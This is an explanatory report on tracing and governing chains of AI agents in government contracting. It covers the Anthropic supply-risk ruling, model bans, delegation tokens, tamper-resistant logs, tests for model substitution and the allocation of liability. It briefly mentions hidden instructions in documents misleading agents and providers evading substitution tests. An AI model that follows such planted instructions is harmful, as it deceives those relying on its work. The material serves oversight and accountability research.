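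On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic, explains that under the majority's reading a supplier can be a risk without bad intent, if it can control how its product works in a way that denies the government some use of it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

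On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and no later ruling has been reported. For now, the FASCSA designation stands, but not the one under section 3252.

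In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor, which would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty. The ban spared the department from judging which uses were dangerous, but it left contractors to find the uses of Claude in order to end them. Contractors know their own systems better than the department does, though they have little power to make their suppliers answer their questions.

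The reason for a ban should also affect what counts as use. The majority was concerned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training each time it releases a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. That concern applies to a system that will need the next version of Claude, but not to a line of code that Claude wrote in January, because no later version can change that line. The code may contain a mistake, but the Pentagon can check for that as it would in anyone else's code.

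### Chinese models that anyone can download

A ban on Claude is in one respect easy to enforce. Anthropic does not publish the model's parameters, so a company that wants to run it needs an account with Anthropic, a cloud host or a reseller. Somebody receives a bill, and the right company can usually find a record if it looks. A company can copy an open-weight model without an account or a bill, and the model's maker cannot list the people who run it.

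Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The ban also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism. Section 6604 calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek "or its successors" from the intelligence agencies' systems.

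Extending a ban to successors stops a developer from escaping it by releasing the same model under a new name. But it is unclear which models count as successors. DeepSeek's next model clearly would. A model that an American company made by adapting DeepSeek's parameters might too, although DeepSeek had no part in making it and may not know it exists.

Compliance with a ban on an open-weight model is also hard to check once another company has built the model into its own product. A contractor's programmers see the name of their coding tool but not of the model inside it, and the toolmaker may treat its choice of model as a trade secret. Congress could require companies that sell to contractors to disclose the models they build on. Disclosure would be useful even without a ban, because a buyer who learned of a flaw in one model could find out which products used that model.

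### What counts as using a model

The difficulties are clearest in four cases that could arise in the benefits example. Suppose the agency copies the FASCSA test and forbids anyone from using one developer's products "as part of the performance" of the contract.

The document platform buys access to a summarising service from a reseller, which runs the banned developer's model under its own brand. The platform has used the model, however many companies are in between, because the developer made the product that wrote the summary. The reseller knows whose model it is, as does any cloud host that runs the model for it. The platform might find out by asking the reseller, and the consultancy could then ask the platform. If the reseller refuses to name its supplier, the platform cannot honestly promise that the model is absent and would be wise to buy elsewhere.

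**A fine-tuned model.** The translation company downloads a model that a university made by training the banned developer's open-weight model on Vietnamese medical texts. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, so most of what the original model learned is still there. If the agency fears hidden behaviour, it should count this as use of the banned developer's model, because the extra training may not remove that behaviour. If it fears that the developer will change or withdraw its service, it has much less reason to count this as use, because the developer has no control over a copy on someone else's servers. A contract should therefore state whether the ban covers derived models.

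The university knows which model it started from, and if it has published this, the translation company can find out too. But the information may disappear after a few more steps. Jewitt and colleagues found that licence terms often vanished between a model and the applications built on it, and a developer who drops the licence may also leave out which earlier models were used. Technical tests can sometimes show that two models are related, but the consultancy would need access to the translation company's model to run them.

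**A model trained on another's outputs.** The commercial model's developer trained it partly on the banned model's answers, a method known as distillation. The commercial model may closely imitate the banned one, but it contains none of the banned model's parameters. The developer used the banned model during training, probably before the agency signed any contract, so that use is hard to describe as use in performing the agency's contract. The same is true of code that Claude wrote before a contractor won the work.

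An agency could write a broader ban to include such training, but hardly anyone could comply. Developers train models on text from the web, much of which was generated by other models, so a strict reading might exclude almost every recent model. A developer would know if it had deliberately collected a million answers from the banned model, but it might not know if it had picked up a few thousand by accident. The banned developer may notice an account that sends an unusual number of questions, but it can't see what the customer does with the answers. If the agency cares about distillation, it could limit the ban to deliberate, large-scale training on the banned model's outputs and ask the developer to declare it.

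The platform's orchestrating agent sends each appeal to whichever of four models is cheapest at that moment, and one of the four is banned. Only the appeals sent to the banned model count as use of it. The platform can identify those appeals if it logs the model behind every call. Without such a log, its suppliers' bills may show that it used the banned model that month, but not for which customer.

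Spot checks would often miss the use of a banned model. Suppose the agent chooses the banned model for one call in fifty, at random. If the consultancy checks 20 calls, it has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of finding no use of that model. It would have to check 149 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice the uses would probably cluster in the hours when the banned model was cheap, so checks made at the same time every day could miss all of them.

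The platform can take the banned model off the agent's list for this customer, which is easier than tracing whether the agent used it. It should do this before signing a statement that it does not use the model, because otherwise a price change could lead the agent to switch to that model an hour later, making the statement false.

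## Recording who delegated what, and finding where a fault arose

Taking a banned model off the agent's list affects only future appeals. If the man complains that the summary of his appeal left out the dates on his doctor's letter, the benefits agency has to find out which agents handled the letter, who authorised them, and which one lost the dates. If every company keeps digital credentials and logs, the agency can answer the first two questions fairly well, but even complete records may not show which agent lost the dates.

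### An identity for each agent

Agents often work under a person's login. If the consultancy's employee lets the orchestrating agent use her account, the records will show that she sent the letter to the translation company, and nobody can tell afterwards which steps she took herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, recommends delegated authority instead. Under this approach, the agent has its own identity and shows separately that it is acting for her.

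The platform can give its agent a private cryptographic key to sign each request, and other companies can check the signature with the matching public key. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, recommends this over a secret that both sides hold, because attackers are more likely to obtain shared secrets in automated systems.

An identity of this kind may contain no information about the model inside the agent. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres, shows which machine or container is running but not which model weights it uses. The translation company could replace its agent's model without changing the agent's identity.

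### Passing authority along in a token

Many proposals for recording delegation build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their accounts. A server issues an access token, which one program presents to another. *RFC 8693*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how a program can exchange a token it has received for a new one that suits the next service.

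In the benefits example, the exchanges could run as follows:

1. The employee logs in and allows the orchestrating agent to work on one appeal.
2. The agent obtains a token for calling the translation company. The token names the employee as the subject and the orchestrating agent as the actor.
3. The translation agent cannot read a handwritten page, so it exchanges this token for one that a handwriting-recognition service will accept. The translation agent is now the current actor, and the orchestrating agent moves one level down as an earlier actor.

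In simplified form, the last token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "employee at the consultancy",
  "aud": "handwriting service",
  "scope": "read page 3 of the appeal",
  "exp": "10:31",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrating agent" }
  }
}
```

The first four lines give the token's subject, the service it is meant for (its audience), what it permits, and when it expires. Each "act" claim names an actor, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. The token therefore records the path from the employee to the translation agent.

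The handwriting service can make only limited use of that history. Under the IETF standard, it must base its decision on the main part of the token and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the agency had banned the orchestrating agent, the service could not refuse the request for that reason without departing from the standard.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also has no common rules for building, preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. A token server might drop the orchestrating agent from the history and still issue a valid token. Their draft gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same throughout. In its stricter versions, every actor also signs proof of its own step, and the token carries a running cryptographic commitment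 to the steps so far, so an altered earlier step would no longer match the record.

Under the draft, a company that receives a request joins the chain only if its agent then calls another service. This matters for medical letters because the handwriting service would hold a page of the man's appeal without appearing as an actor. It would be named only as the token's audience, unless it signed an optional acknowledgement that it had accepted the request. An agency that wants to trace data as well as authority should require that acknowledgement.

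None of this is settled, and the draft lapses on 17 December 2026 unless it is renewed. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the US standards body NIST and industry groups see the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption.

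### Narrowing, limiting and withdrawing authority

Attenuation means narrowing authority at each handoff so that a delegate never holds more than its delegator. The employee may read the whole file, the translation agent only the Vietnamese pages, and the handwriting service only page 3. The OIDC-A proposal requires this narrowing at each step.

Attenuation does not ensure that the first grant is sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the scope of that grant, while cryptography only stops later delegates from expanding it. If the orchestrating agent gives the translation agent access to the whole file, the translation agent can validly pass that access on.

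Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that fixed tokens suit agents badly because agents keep starting new tasks and involving other agents. Their system keeps delegations in a live graph and checks it at every request. An agent may open a document only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation where the document belongs and a chain of valid delegations links the agent to a person who may open the document.

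Each delegation can carry its own limits. With a depth limit of zero, the translation agent may do the work but may not delegate any of it. With a limit of one, it may delegate to the handwriting service, but that service may not delegate further. A delegation can also expire after an hour, apply only in the EU, or require approval from two people.

Withdrawing authority is easier in a live graph than with tokens, which often stay valid until they expire. This is one reason to keep tokens short-lived. The token in the IETF's worked example lasts 60 seconds. In the graph, removing a delegation ends the agent's access at the next check, unless another valid chain supports it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that applies the same principle to shared agents. If one customer withdrew its delegation, the translation agent could continue working for the others.

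The checks are fast enough for everyday use. Ibrahim and Li tested the system on invented permission data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but some slow checks raised the mean to as much as 2.2 times the mean for the same data without agents. They also proved that the system grants an agent access only if a person at the start of the chain has the same access. A malicious instruction hidden in a letter could still mislead the agent but could not give it new permissions.

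These guarantees hold only if every request goes through a checkpoint, and the design assumes one central authority that all the agents can reach. The benefits chain has no such authority, and nearly every handoff is from one company to another. South likewise finds that OAuth works well for agents within one organisation but may fall short between organisations.

NIST's work also starts with an organisation's own agents. In February 2026 it asked for comments on a planned demonstration project, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project will focus on internal agents that an enterprise can see and control. NIST (2026) has since finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The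 consultancy could therefore find good guidance for its own agents, but the agency mostly needs to trace other companies' agents.

Tokens control access to a file but not what happens to copies of it. Once the translation agent has downloaded the letter, revoking its token stops it from fetching the letter again but does not delete the copy. A depth limit of zero also does not stop the agent from sending the copy to a service that doesn't require a token. The translation company's own software has to block that transfer.

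### Permission, compliance and cause

A valid token shows that someone allowed an agent to do something, but not that the agent did it, did it properly, or caused what happened next. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), who are promoting their own protocol for settling transactions between agents, separate six questions: whether the agent was allowed to act, what it did, whether this met its obligation, who or what caused any failure, what loss followed, and what should happen as a result. In one of their examples, an agent has permission to book a flight but books one to the wrong airport.

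The translation agent might hold a valid token, open only the pages it was allowed to, and still leave out the dates. It might also use an expired token and translate every word correctly. In that case, it would have broken the rules without causing the error, and an investigator who looked only at tokens would blame the wrong company.

### Logs and component inventories

Finding out what the agents did requires logs, but even a long log may lack the necessary detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between logging an action and keeping enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "translation requested, 10:29" records the request but not which pages the agent sent, or where. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the platform doesn't log each page's destination, nobody can tell from its log whether the agent used an unlisted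 translation company.

Nian and colleagues also rank logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, each entry includes a hash of the previous one (a short code calculated from its contents), so if someone later changes an entry, the hash no longer matches. At the highest level, outsiders can use digital signatures to check the log without trusting the system that produced it. The platform has to sign the entries when it makes them, because a signature added after the man complains cannot rule out earlier changes.

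Such logging can add little delay. A tool developed by some of the same researchers intercepts an agent's actions, checks each against a policy and signs a record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond. But its records identified the program that carried out an action more reliably than the chain of delegations behind it. Storing the token's list of actors with each log entry would partly fix this.

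A component inventory records what a system is made of. A software bill of materials lists the programs in a product, and an AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for this information. The translation company's inventory might name its open-weight model, the earlier model it was adapted from, and the handwriting service.

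Inventories would help contractors follow a ban on a named developer, because a contractor could search a set of files instead of writing to every supplier. An inventory shows what a system contains or may call, but only a log can show which components handled a particular appeal. The log must also record each component's version, because the inventory changes with every update.

An inventory is also only as reliable as the supplier that wrote it. It may include a hash of the model file, which anyone with the file can recalculate. Customers can do this for an open-weight model, but not for the commercial model, because they never see its file. Ramil and colleagues criticise schemes in which an outside body vouches for a model's hash, because these schemes don't check that the agent is still running that model.

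### Two measures of how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log connects actions to the parties behind them. For each relevant action, the full responsibility chain runs from whoever carried it out back to the person who started the task. The recovered chain is the part that an investigator can reconstruct without a gap, counting from the one who carried it out. The measures are then:

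Attribution completeness = actions whose full chain is recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth = total length of the recovered chains ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose an investigator collects the following from the companies' logs after the man's complaint:

| Action | Full chain, starting with whoever acted | Recovered chain | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the pages for translation | Orchestrating agent, employee | Orchestrating agent, employee | 2 of 2 |
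| Translate the pages | Translation agent, orchestrating agent, employee | Translation agent, orchestrating agent | 2 of 3 |
| Read the handwritten page | Handwriting service, translation agent, orchestrating agent, employee | Handwriting service | 1 of 4 |
| Send the English text for summary | Orchestrating agent, employee | Orchestrating agent, employee | 2 of 2 |
| Write the summary | Commercial model, cloud host, orchestrating agent, employee | Commercial model, cloud host, orchestrating agent, employee | 4 of 4 |

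The investigator has recovered three of the five chains in full, so attribution completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2.2, compared with a true average of 3. Both gaps are on the translation branch, where the original letter went. If the translation company had logged the nested token and passed it on, and the handwriting service had kept it, completeness would be 1 and depth would be 3.

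Chain depth can mislead on its own. A system that always recovers four of five participants has a depth of 4 and a completeness of 0, while a system that recovers both of its two participants has a depth of 2 and a completeness of 1. Completeness alone can also mislead, because a chain missing one name scores the same as a chain missing every name. It would be sensible to report both measures for each branch of the chain, alongside the true average length.

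The agency can calculate either measure only if it knows the full chain, which an incomplete log does not show. If the translation agent had called the handwriting service without recording it, the third row would be missing from the table and completeness would appear to be 0.75. The agency could get a more reliable figure by arranging test appeals whose route the companies have fixed in advance. It would still have to decide what score is good enough, because Nian and colleagues offer no thresholds.

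### Why companies keep logs to themselves

The investigator in this example had help from five companies, but real companies may be reluctant to share their logs. The platform's logs may reveal its prompts, its suppliers and how it divides up the work. A consultancy with that information could copy the product or go directly to the translation company. Logs from a shared service may also contain other customers' data. And a log might prove that the company holding it lost the dates, so the company's lawyers will probably want to hand over no more than they have to.

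Privacy law gives companies a more legitimate reason to limit what they log. A log detailed enough to reconstruct an error may hold a second copy of the man's medical letter. Nian and colleagues don't resolve this conflict, but they suggest redaction and hashes as possible remedies. For example, the translation company could keep only a hash of the translation it returned, while the agency kept the text. If a dispute arose, the hash would show whether the agency's copy was the one the company had sent, but not whether the translation was correct.

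Prasad and colleagues' draft allows for companies that want to keep their suppliers secret. A token can disclose the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. In the versions with signed proofs, the platform could hide the translation company's name from the cloud host, and an auditor could still check the chain later if every company had kept its proofs.

Audit rights help only against companies that have granted them. According to Nian and colleagues, it is an open research problem how several companies with partial records could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the complete record. Until someone solves it, the parties could agree in advance on an independent auditor, who would receive the logs for a named incident and report only the conclusion. Such an audit would be too expensive to run for every missing date, but reasonable for a fault that affected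 hundreds of appeals.

### Checking that the promised model answered

A log may list the promised model when a different one did the work. A company that promises an expensive model can save money by running a cheaper one, and the customer sees only the text it produces. The usual test is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the promised model, then compare the answers. Because a model's wording can vary each time it answers the same prompt, a tester needs several answers to each prompt and a statistical test of whether the two sets plausibly came from the same model.

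In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied such a test to companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Of 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one model, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove that those companies cheated, because a company may compress a model to run it faster, or use different settings, without thinking of it as another model.

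A company that expects a test can make substitution much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting subtle changes such as compression, or the use of another model for a random share of requests. If the translation company used a cheaper model for one request in ten, a sample of 20 answers would contain two from that model on average. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigned to each word are stronger, but many services do not reveal them. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can sign a statement of which model it is running. This would be better evidence than an inventory, if the company agrees to use it.

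The platform could test the translation company fairly easily, because it can download the same open-weight model for comparison. It could test the cloud host by comparing the host's answers with those from the developer's own service. Neither comparison would reveal that the developer had changed the model everywhere while keeping its name. A test run after the complaint also wouldn't show which model had handled the man's letter weeks earlier.

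### Finding the fault with complete records

Even if every company hands over detailed, signed logs and ran the model it promised, someone still has to work out where the dates disappeared. Nian and colleagues note that a log records what each step did but not what it relied on. A log may show that the commercial model received the translated letter, but not whether the model used it.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in systems where one team can see everything. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues closely analysed 150 transcripts and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. Human annotators agreed well on the labels (kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then used a language model to label more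 than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems.

It is easier to identify the kind of failure than who caused it, and some kinds may have no single culprit. If the platform's workflow never tells the translation agent to preserve dates, every agent may have followed its instructions. The fault then lies with whoever designed the workflow, who does not appear in the log.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their Who&When benchmark contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the responsible agent and its decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.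 Models were better at identifying the agent when shown the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they went through the log one step at a time.

Later work has improved on this. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures created by planting errors in successful runs or by replaying failed runs with corrections. On Who&When, it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%. *AgentRx*, by Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), checks each step against explicit rules and lists violations as evidence for a person to review. The models in the original Who&When tests are also well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher. Even so, a tool would need to be far more accurate than 53.5% before the agency could fairly use it to decide which company should pay. A less accurate tool could still help an investigator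 decide where to look first.

Another method works when the final text has survived but the logs have not. It slightly alters each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. Nian and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it attributed 82% to 87% of text fragments to the right agent in tests with four to six agents. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method requires every company to add the pattern beforehand. Because it identifies who wrote a passage, it is not much help when the complaint is that something was left out.

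The idea of a decisive error doesn't work well when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose the translation agent left out the dates, but the commercial model would have dropped them from the summary anyway. Correcting the translation alone would not have put the dates in the summary, so the translation agent's mistake would not count as decisive, even though the agency would want both faults fixed.

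An investigator who has the original inputs can test for this by rerunning the task with one part changed. They could give the commercial model a careful human translation of the letter and see whether the dates appear in the summary. The model's answers vary, so they would need to repeat both versions. If the dates appeared in 2 of 20 summaries based on the machine translation and 18 of 20 based on the human one, the translation would be the main problem. If they appeared in 2 of 20 both times, the investigator should look at the summarising step, although the translation might be faulty as well.

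This experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than reading the logs, but it depends on choices the companies made before anyone complained. Someone must have kept the letter, the translation and the exact instructions to each model, and the same version of the commercial model must still be available. The translation company can keep its downloaded model indefinitely, but if the developer of the commercial model has retired the version that wrote the summary, the investigator can test only its replacement.

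## Who bears the loss when a chain fails

Suppose the investigator's reruns show that the translation agent probably lost the dates. By then the official has rejected the man's appeal because the summary omitted the dates, and the man has gone ten months without his €800 monthly disability payment.

The benefits agency has kept the €8,000 it should have paid him, so the simplest remedy would be to correct the decision and pay him late. If the benefit rules don't allow back payment, he has to claim compensation from someone or bear the loss himself.

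### One party for everything, or each for its share

Under concentrated liability, one party answers for everything below it in the chain. The main argument for this is that the man knows the agency and might learn the consultancy's name, but could spend years in court trying to find out what a translation agent did. The argument also assumes that the liable party has the money to pay him and can reduce the risk, for example by choosing better suppliers.

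*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law as a precedent. When many employees contribute to a harm, the law can hold their firm liable as a single entity. The comparison works well for a platform that runs ten of its own agents, but less well for a chain of separate companies. A firm can instruct and dismiss its employees, while the consultancy has no such power over the translation company.

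Under divided liability, each party pays for its own share of the fault. This seems fairer to a consultancy that did its job properly, and it gives the translation company a reason to test its agent. But it assumes that each company can pay and that someone can work out the shares, and tools for finding the responsible agent still make many mistakes.

Many courts apply joint and several liability. The court may divide the fault, but the victim can collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which then has to seek the others' shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explained the rule to them with an example in which an AI deployer bears 20% of the fault and an AI user bears 80% but has no money. The victim, who is owed $100,000, can recover all of it from the deployer.

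Suppose the translation company, now bankrupt, was 80% at fault for the missing dates and the platform was 20% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the platform owes the man €8,000. If each company owes only its own share, he gets €1,600. If he was himself 10% at fault, perhaps because he sent a blurred copy of the letter, comparative negligence would reduce the €8,000 to €7,200. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a company cannot pay, because joint and several liability makes the solvent companies, rather than the victim, absorb the unpaid share.

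### Liability firebreaks

In Google DeepMind's framework, liability normally passes up the chain one contract at a time, as under privity. But Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain, the person who started the task cannot reasonably check the distant delegates, so nobody really answers for the result.

One proposal is to set liability firebreaks, which are points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human who gave the task for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against its delegates' failures. The proposal describes this liability as "non-transitive", presumably because the party that accepts it cannot send the user further down the chain for compensation. That party could still claim against its own suppliers.

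An AI agent has no money, so the company that runs it has to accept the liability. In the benefits example, the contract might put a firebreak wherever the platform's agent sends text to another company. If the agent selects a translation company that the platform has tested, the platform accepts the liability and the work continues. If the agent finds an unfamiliar handwriting service, it stops and asks the consultancy's employee.

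The employee may know nothing about the service either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without much thought. The proposal is also not entirely clear about who pays if she approves the service and it makes a mistake. If her approval makes the consultancy liable, the platform has an incentive to ask her to approve every handoff. A buyer could prevent this by making the platform liable for all routine handoffs and allowing approval requests only in listed circumstances.

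The framework calls for stricter firebreaks for tasks that nobody can undo. The letter can be translated again as long as the original exists, but once a company has copied the letter, nobody can reliably get that copy back. This is a good reason to put a firebreak before the platform sends the letter, even if the translation seems routine.

A firebreak protects whoever delegated the task, and the man did not delegate it. The platform would owe its promise to the consultancy, and the consultancy might make a similar promise to the agency. The man would benefit directly only if the contract gave appellants a right to claim under it, which many legal systems allow if the wording is clear.

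Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that delegates put up a bond before they start work. The delegator can challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't resolve. If someone discovers an error after the period ends, the delegate's reputation score falls but it keeps its bond.

This would work better for errors that show up quickly. The man may not learn about the missing dates for months, by which time the translation company would have its money back. A longer dispute period would be expensive. If the company had to put up €8,000 for each letter and translated 500 letters in a six-month period, it would have €4 million tied up.

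### Caps, indemnities and insurance

A company that accepts liability may not have the money to pay. Suppose the translation agent made the same mistake in 300 letters and each appellant lost €8,000, or €2.4 million in total. The consultancy has promised to compensate all of them. It pays the platform €60,000 a year, and the platform pays the translation company €12,000. Each supplier's contract has a liability cap, so the supplier must pay no more than one year's fees if something goes wrong.

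| Company | Pays out | Recovers from its supplier | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | €2,400,000 | €60,000 | €2,340,000 |
| Platform | €60,000 | €12,000 | €48,000 |
| Translation company | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 |

The translation company made the mistake but bears only 0.5% of the loss, while the consultancy bears 97.5%. These figures are invented, but *The Indemnification Gap* (2026), a software practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical dispute with the same proportions. In that dispute, the vendor's liability is capped at the annual subscription fee, and the loss is forty times that fee.

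A large consultancy might survive this, but a firm with ten employees would probably go bankrupt and leave most of the appellants unpaid. Small contractors that understand the risk may not bid. Concentrated liability therefore works best when the buyer checks that the contractor can pay, though such checks favour large firms.

The caps may be fair. If one letter in 10,000 leads to an €8,000 loss, unlimited liability would cost the translation company an average of 80 cents a letter, which may be more than it charges. Without a cap, it would have to raise its price or refuse disability appeals.

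The consultancy could ask the platform for an indemnity, a promise to cover the consultancy's losses from certain events, such as errors by the platform's suppliers. But a cap can apply to an indemnity too unless the contract exempts it, and the platform may be no better able to pay €2.4 million than the consultancy.

Insurance could solve this problem if the policy covers the loss, but some policies may exclude losses caused by AI. In the man's case, the insurer could blame the translation agent, while the consultancy could blame its reviewer for missing the error, because ordinary professional insurance is meant to cover human mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), insurers, like courts and regulators, are leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' errors. An agency should read the exclusions in a contractor's policy before relying on the contractor's promise to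 pay.

Liability for the whole loss can also fall on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The bank's reasoning is understandable, because it cannot control an agent that its customer chose, but the customer may have no more control over the agent and is much less able to absorb a loss.

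### Dividing the loss by degree of delegation

Yuan Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a formula for dividing responsibility along a chain. It uses a delegation degree, α, for the fraction of decision authority that each party hands to the next. At 0, the next agent only makes a recommendation. At 1, it acts without any review. The accountability weight of agent *j* is

wⱼ = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ) × (1 − αⱼ₊₁),

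and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. An agent's weight is therefore the authority that reached it, minus the part it passed on.

Suppose the consultancy's employee gives the orchestrating agent a degree of 0.9, that agent gives the translation agent 0.8, and the translation agent gives the handwriting service 0.5. If each company pays for its own agent, the man's loss divides as follows:

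| Party | Calculation | Weight | Share of €8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 (not in Sun's formula) | €800 |
| Platform | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 | €1,440 |
| Translation company | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 | €2,880 |
| Handwriting service | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 | €2,880 |

Sun claims in a lemma that the weights sum to 1, but the three weights defined in the paper sum to 0.9. Each weight except the last is the difference between two successive products, so these weights add up to the first product minus the last, 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. Adding the last agent's weight of 0.36 gives 0.9, which is the first degree. Sun's proof has 1 where the first degree should be. The lemma is true only if the first degree is 1, or if the original delegator's remaining 0.1 is also counted. If that 0.1 is left out, nobody would owe the man the last €800, and the consultancy that chose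 the platform would owe him nothing.

Sun also gives a ceiling on any agent's weight, 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the highest degree in the chain and *k* is the number of agents. For this chain the ceiling is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, far above the largest weight, 0.36. One step in the proof fails for this chain, because it would limit the platform's weight to 0.09, half its actual value. The ceiling is still correct because no weight can exceed the first degree, but 0.9 would be a simpler and tighter limit. Sun has published a plan for experiments but no results yet.

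Even with the arithmetic corrected, the degree of delegation is a poor measure of fault. The handwriting service owes €2,880 even if it read the page perfectly and the translation agent then dropped the dates. A party can also reduce its share of the loss by being careless. If the platform stopped checking the translations, the degree it passes on would rise from 0.8 to 1 and its own weight would fall from 0.18 to zero.

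It is also unclear what a degree of 0.8 means for a translation. Sun describes partial delegation as blending the agent's action with a standard one. This makes sense for an investment portfolio, where an agent can choose 80% of the holdings, but a date in a translation can't be partly accepted. The degrees may be more useful as a record of who had control, since a party with no say in a decision can hardly be at fault for it.

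Under negligence law, by contrast, a failure to check can increase liability. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that someone who carelessly chooses the first AI agent could be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision, so the platform's decision to stop checking would increase its share of the loss.

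*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would instead divide liability by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output. A company that removed a model's safety guardrails, for example, would take on liability that the model's developer would otherwise bear. This is less helpful when nobody intended to drop the dates. The same paper makes a more useful suggestion based on American law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which each contributor pays a share unless it can show that it should not. The translation company would then have a reason to keep records of its translations.

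*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging developers by how the AI tended to behave at deployment, and users by how they used an AI with those tendencies. If the translation agent was known to drop dates from handwritten letters, its developer would be responsible for that weakness, and the platform would be responsible for sending it handwritten letters without a check.

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) presents an economic model of a chain in which each agent chooses the next. Dividing the man's loss equally among the four companies would cost each €2,000, however well it had chosen. Under another rule in the paper, each agent pays the difference between the loss that followed from its position in the chain and the lowest loss possible from there. The first agent also pays the loss that even the best route would have caused. This gives the platform a good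 reason to pick a reliable translation company. But the model assumes that everyone knows the loss on every route, including the ones nobody took, and a court deciding the man's case would not have that information.

### Why chains may become too long

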